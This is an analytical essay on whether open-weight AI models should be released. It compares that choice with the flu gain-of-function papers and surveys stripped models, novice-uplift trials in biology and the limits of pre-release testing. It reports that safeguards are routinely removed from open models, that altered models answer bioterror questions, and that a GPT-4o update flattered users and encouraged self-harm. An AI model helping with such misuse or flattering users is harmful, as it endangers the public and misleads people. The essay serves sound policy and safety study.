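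These calculations assume that people would notice any attack. Adam and colleagues point out that experts often struggle to tell natural outbreaks from unnatural ones. A small outbreak near a poultry farm would probably look natural, and nobody has settled the origin of Covid-19 despite years of investigation. A failed attempt might leave no trace. A government that used the papers in a weapons programme would try hard to keep it secret.

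Nobody can observe what would have happened if the journals had withheld the papers. Perhaps the details would have leaked within a year, or perhaps one would-be attacker gave up for an unrelated reason. The same problem affects the benefits, since nobody can prove that the response in Cambodia prevented anything. The botulinum case was unusual because another laboratory could test the supposed danger directly, and it found that an existing antitoxin worked.

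### Thousands of stripped models

People already misuse open-weight models, and the clearest documented harm involves images. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Language models with their safeguards removed are also easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of their use in cybercrime, found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. One user can download a model many times, so the number of users must be far lower. The site had labelled only about 17 percent of these models as unsuitable for some audiences.

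The security company 10a Labs made a more recent count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Between January 2024 and March 2026, it identified 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool made stripping easier in late 2025. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of stripped versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release, so OpenAI was right to test the model on the assumption that people would remove its safeguards.

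10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. It classified 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The other 75 percent could serve either good or bad purposes, and a stripped model is not in itself a crime. The number of programs doesn't show how many people use them, but together they had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark. That is roughly seven each, so many probably have very few users. About 41 percent of the stripped models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. An AI model did the initial sorting of the models on Hugging Face.

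Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap for AI in general. Criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Hosted models may therefore look worse in the evidence than open-weight ones simply because their developers can see how people use them.

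No one has yet tied a mass-casualty attack to an open-weight model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats the first large attack using AI as still to come. The statistical problem is worse than for the flu papers because the models are so new. Gpt-oss has been public for about 16 months. By the same standard as before, 16 months without an attack can't rule out even an 89 percent chance of one per year. Other evidence makes such a figure absurd, but the lack of attacks so far adds almost nothing to that evidence. By the time the record is long enough to be more informative, people will have moved on to more capable models with no record of their own.

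### Trying to take weights back

Developers have rarely tried to withdraw released weights. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, saying it had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights, and copies soon reappeared online. The episode did no known harm, but it shows how little time a developer has to notice a mistake before others copy the weights.

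The stripped models are even harder to remove. 10a Labs found that volunteers made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, usually hosted on accounts other than the original publisher's and sometimes on other sites. One account that had published 936 copies, about 11 percent of the total, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs concludes that taking down a single source does not remove the model from circulation.

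That is true of any one model, but the same data suggest websites could do more. Three accounts had made 52 percent of the compressed copies, and the instructions for 43 percent of the programs mentioned the same download service. The main sites could stop hosting models whose makers advertise them for crime, which would at least hinder casual users. Nobody seems to have tested how much a sustained effort would achieve, and the low rate of labelling on Hugging Face suggests the sites have not tried very hard.

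### Benefits that are harder to count

Open-weight models have also produced benefits. Outside researchers can examine and attack them without asking permission, and the International AI Safety Report's update notes that companies with closed models often adopt safety practices first developed on open ones. So people who never download a model can benefit from its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open-weight models spread power more widely, which is a benefit even if they are no better than hosted ones.

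Some of the techniques that 10a Labs describes for removing safeguards come from academic papers. The findings in those papers can help attackers, but they may also help developers build stronger safeguards.

No one appears to have counted the benefits of releasing weights as carefully as 10a Labs counted the stripped models. Counting research papers or business users would overstate the benefits, because some of those researchers and businesses could have used a hosted model. An accurate count would include only what people could not have done without the weights, which is as hard to observe as an attack that never happened.

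### When would anyone know?

A decision-maker can learn from a release only if harm becomes visible, someone connects it to the release, and there is still time to respond. The chances of meeting these conditions are different for common harms, such as fraud and abusive images, than for a biological attack.

| | Ferret papers | Open-weight models: common harms | Open-weight models: biological attack |
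| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How soon would harm show? | Perhaps after years, since an attacker must first repeat difficult laboratory work | Within days or weeks | Perhaps after months or years, since an attacker still needs a laboratory |
| Who would notice? | Doctors and flu laboratories, who might think the outbreak was natural | Victims, police and websites, but rarely the developer | Doctors and laboratories, who might never learn that a model had helped |
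| What could anyone still do? | Contain the outbreak and develop vaccines | Prosecute offenders, remove the most accessible copies and improve other defences | Contain the outbreak, develop vaccines and tighten controls on laboratory supplies |

Harms such as fraud happen often enough for a government to learn from them. If somebody collected the figures, and fraud rose after one kind of release but stayed level after another, officials could adjust the rules. They could learn little from those figures about biological attacks, which involve different people and much more difficult work. A model might be very useful to fraudsters and useless to a terrorist, or the reverse.

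For rare disasters, waiting for proof means waiting until one happens. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. A partial solution is to look for signs that are more common than attacks and would show up sooner, such as failed plots, suspicious orders for laboratory supplies, or trials in which novices use a model to do harmless laboratory work.

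Writing predictions down in advance also helps. The board's members never said how many imitators or what kind of outbreak would prove them right, so people on both sides can still claim that events support them. The Belfer Center's paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could likewise state what harm it expects, how it would detect that harm, and what evidence would make it keep the next model's weights private.

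## Where a scientific paper and a released model differ

Fouchier and Kawaoka wrote their papers for other virologists. A reader without that training could have studied them closely and still not known what to do in a laboratory. A language model can explain the same material to a beginner, answer follow-up questions and suggest why an experiment failed. If that help works, many more people could do harm, which is a strong reason to be more careful with weights than with papers.

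### How much a model helps a beginner

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test, a 2023 hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 17 people pretended to be bioterrorists and spent one to three hours working out how to obtain the 1918 flu virus. The organizers chose a virus that would probably fail to spread today, since most people have some immunity to its descendants. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version almost always refused, while the second, which other developers had altered to answer anything, nearly always answered. Nobody got all the information they needed, though one person came very close.

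Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards were. Their experiment can't support that, because it had no group with only a search engine. It showed that an altered model helps more than one with its safeguards intact, but not that either helps more than the internet does. They acknowledged that websites and scientific papers already contained enough to map out several routes to the virus.

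Later studies added the missing comparison group of people working without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two early ones. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with a model and those written without one.

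By February 2026 the results on computer-based tasks looked very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on problems from eight sets of tests related to biosecurity. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one task, either with AI or without it. Everyone could search the web, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

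AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, a little more than threefold. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them.

A score of 17 percent still means most answers were wrong. Ten people is a small sample for most of the written questions, and all the participants knew whether they had AI. The team also reports that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but some may have had difficulty they didn't mention.

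One task, the most relevant to the flu papers, gave a different result. The team handed participants the main published paper on the subject, and those with AI scored 0.534, compared with 0.582 for those without. This is weak support for the argument that a model adds little once someone has the right paper. Few people did this task, the team accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some of the models refused to help. The participants also had technical backgrounds, so they may have needed less explanation than a complete beginner would.

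Laboratory work is harder to study. A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then made the same comparison with 153 people, the largest public trial so far. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off.

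Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI did get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Across all tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

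The models' advice was part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to try something that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been 41 percent instead of 21 percent. Those 29 were probably more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have helped everyone as much. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in the earlier models' advice, and they think a new trial could find a larger effect.

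Researchers also disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory skill provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a beginner can learn basic techniques within weeks and that the simplest kinds of misuse need little more. Expert judgement takes years to acquire, but the paper argues that an attacker may not need it. The trial partly supports this view, since 55 percent of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But more than nine in ten people failed to finish the core tasks, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory and bought the materials.

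Models seem to help more with planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that model-written plans have since proved workable in a laboratory. Someone still has to carry out the plan, but these results are hard to dismiss.

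Even modest help could matter if enough people get it. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble a flu virus. If one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, the expected number of such people among 30,000 would be 0.03. If models expanded the group to 3 million, the expected number would be 3. Real attackers face other obstacles, so the danger would probably grow more slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

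A model's ability to coach people is a reason for more restraint in releasing it than in publishing a paper. The 2025 trial gives some reassurance about models from that summer, but very little about those companies are releasing now.

### Who loses if nobody publishes

The benefit and the danger of a flu paper are in the same few pages, and few people outside virology and public health would notice if the paper never appeared.

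A general-purpose model is useful to accountants, teachers and programmers, hardly any of whom want to know about viruses. Casper and colleagues report that the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Many of those must be repeats, but the model still likely has far more users than a virology paper has readers. Researchers benefit too. The release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best available. Withholding a model therefore deprives many more people of its benefits than withholding a paper does, which argues for less restraint with weights.

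Most users of an open model don't need its dangerous knowledge. An accountant loses nothing if the developer filters hazardous virology out of the training data, whereas redacting the ferret papers would have removed exactly what the flu laboratories wanted. Many users could also switch to a hosted model or an older open one, and would lose only the new model's advantage over that alternative, which may amount to a few months of progress. The breadth of benefit is a good reason not to ban open weights in general, but a much weaker reason to release a particular model without removing the dangerous knowledge.

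A released model also poses a broader range of hazards than a paper. Fouchier's paper would not help someone commit fraud, but a single model may help with fraud, hacking and biology, so a reviewer would need several kinds of expertise. Specialised biological models are more like the flu papers, because their users are mostly biologists and their ability to predict how a virus will behave makes them both valuable and dangerous.

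### What a test can and can't find

The NSABB had to judge the ferret papers by reading them and questioning the researchers. An AI company can let outsiders try the finished model. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of its model, but SecureBio decided how to test it. Because a developer can learn something about each model this way, a blanket policy of withholding weights is harder to justify. A developer also has less excuse for publishing a model it has barely tested.

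Quick tests have become much less useful for ruling out danger, according to lessons from one of the people who ran the 2025 laboratory trial, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models used to score worse than experts on biology questions, which was reassuring. Then OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since o3 was among the models that made little difference in the laboratory trial.

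Trials with real people are more informative but slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models during it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial with 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. METR therefore suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on each model. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards. METR acknowledges that this doesn't work for an irreversible release.

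For open weights, the trial has to happen before release. Its $1.9 million cost is a minor obstacle, because that is about 1 percent or less of the cost of training a leading model. For a company with competitors, the delay is a more serious obstacle than the money.

The developer would also need to run a bigger trial, because a small one could easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

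Even a large trial only measures what a particular group of people can do with a model at a particular time. In 2025, 40 percent of the participants with AI never showed the model a picture of their work. Users may get better at this, and other companies may build helpful tools around a model months after its release. The trial also tested only beginners. Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Teams of experts would be even harder to study because, as METR points out, they are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when they are designing something new.

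Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests are a poor guide to the risk of releasing its weights, because even a perfect score doesn't show what the model could do after someone had removed its refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covered 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10 percent of the dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Every open-weight model refused far fewer than the most cautious models did. Open-weight developers should still improve their refusal rates, if only to stop casual misuse.

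### Altered, combined and overtaken

A paper's text stays the same after publication, although other researchers may build on it. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified in many stages and in several countries. Anyone who modifies a model can add harmful behaviour, and it becomes difficult to say who is responsible.

Developers can also change hosted models, usually to the public's benefit. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm. After outsiders identified the problem, OpenAI restored the previous version. If the weights had been released, OpenAI could not have done this for people running their own copies.

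New tools can make an old model more dangerous even if nobody alters it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* considers language models that can write and run software and use it to operate specialised biological models. With their help, beginners can use tools that were too difficult for them, and experts can try far more designs. Such agents might also make it easier to retrain a biological model on data that its developer deliberately left out. A biological model that was reasonably safe to release in 2024 could therefore become riskier because of a language model that another company releases in 2027, and no test in 2024 could have covered that risk.

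Automation may also reduce the need for hands-on skill. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built it, prepared the materials and dealt with some breakdowns. The study doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work there, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. But it suggests that the obstacles in the 2025 trial may not be permanent.

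The distinction between papers and models may also become less clear. In October 2026 AISI tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that they can, withholding the weights while publishing a detailed paper gives a developer less protection than it thinks.

All these are reasons for more restraint with weights. But newer models overtake old ones, which is a reason for less restraint, at least in computer security. A software company with access to the best hosted models can find and fix its flaws before most attackers find them. Biology is different, because a health service can't protect people from a virus with better software alone. It also needs vaccines, drugs and staff. And an old model keeps its abilities when a better one appears, so a model that could guide an attack in January can still do so in December.

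### No editor to ask

The delay that let the NSABB reconsider the ferret papers depended on the editors of only two journals. A developer can upload its own weights to any site that accepts them, without approval from an editor or reviewer.

No editor reviews a model before its release, so nobody outside the developer will catch a mistake like Microsoft's with WizardLM-2. This doesn't make the model more dangerous, but developers should be more cautious than an author who submits a paper, and they have to create the waiting period themselves.

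Officials could talk to each of the few companies that train leading models, but they could not contact everyone who might publish a small biological model, because those come from far more sources. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries. The survey's researchers examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5 percent of the tools they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source.

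### Accidents

A large part of the case against gain-of-function research was the risk of a laboratory accident. The ferret viruses could have escaped even if nobody had read the papers. Weights can't infect the person who handles them, which is the clearest reason for less restraint with weights. For the same reason, estimates of deaths per laboratory-year can't be used to estimate the danger of releasing a model, although people sometimes cite them that way.

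Careless use is a closer parallel. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* discusses it briefly in an appendix. One example is the Morris worm, which a graduate student released on the early internet without meaning any harm, and which spread much more aggressively than he expected. Zhang and colleagues worry that a well-meaning person might similarly use a model to attempt biology work that he can't do safely. So a released model could contribute to a laboratory accident, but only if somebody else has a laboratory and takes the risk.

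Shevlane and Dafoe point out that accidental harm sometimes comes from a defect in the technology itself, in which case the developer can delay publication until it has fixed the defect. This advice is especially good for open weights, because a correction after release reaches only the people who choose to download it. Fixing defects does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, where the model works exactly as the attacker wants.

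### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The main argument of *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* is about deliberate misuse. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have obtained it. The same two conditions apply to defenders, but they also need enough people to work on a defence, an effective defence to be possible, and that defence to reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. The table applies these conditions to a flu paper, a software flaw and a released model.

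| | Flu paper | Software flaw | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Only if they have a skilled laboratory and plenty of time | Often, since flaws are fairly easy to find | Few could train a leading model, but they might download a rival's |
| Who can use it? | Trained virologists with a laboratory | Almost anyone, once somebody has written an attack program | Anyone with a suitable computer, though a biological attack also needs a laboratory |
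| Is there a good defence? | Partly, through surveillance, vaccines and drugs | Usually, and often within weeks | It depends on the misuse |
| How does the defence reach people? | Slowly, through each country's health services | Quickly, often by automatic update | By software update for hacking, but by changes in habits or institutions for much else |

The case for publication is strongest for software flaws. The company gets a private warning, writes a fix and sends it to users, and publication then helps everyone learn from the mistake. The timing still matters, as the Firefox attacks in October showed.

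Many harmful uses of AI have no such correction. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to monitor private calls and deal with the false alarms.

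A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use its findings but could not have discovered them themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For the ferret papers, it consisted mainly of competent virologists who had not thought of the experiment or had not known whether it would work. Releasing weights helps people who could never have paid to train the model. If the model can also give users step-by-step help, the zone includes much less skilled people, who would have gained nothing from the paper.

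People often defend a release by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, because otherwise ten developers could each use the other nine as an excuse. But it goes too far when a developer is deciding whether to release a model whose equivalent is already on thousands of computers, since withholding another copy protects hardly anyone. Their rule is most useful for a model that would be the first of its kind available for download.

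The warning about borrowing norms was a response to AI researchers using arguments from computer security. The creators of Grover, an AI model that generates fake news, justified publishing it by saying that defenders need to study an attack. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 compared its delay of several months with the usual delay of a month or so before a software flaw is disclosed. Both arguments depend on defenders being able to fix the problem once they know about it.

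Some published weaknesses are hard to fix, as happened with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in every building that used a master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a weakness was normal.

A developer that publishes weights "so that defenders can prepare" should be able to name those defenders and say what they would do with the weights, as the NSABB's majority could for Fouchier's paper. It should also explain why hosted access would not be enough. Safety researchers who want to make safeguards harder to remove need the weights because they have to alter the model themselves, but a hosted model would probably be enough for most vaccine researchers and software companies.
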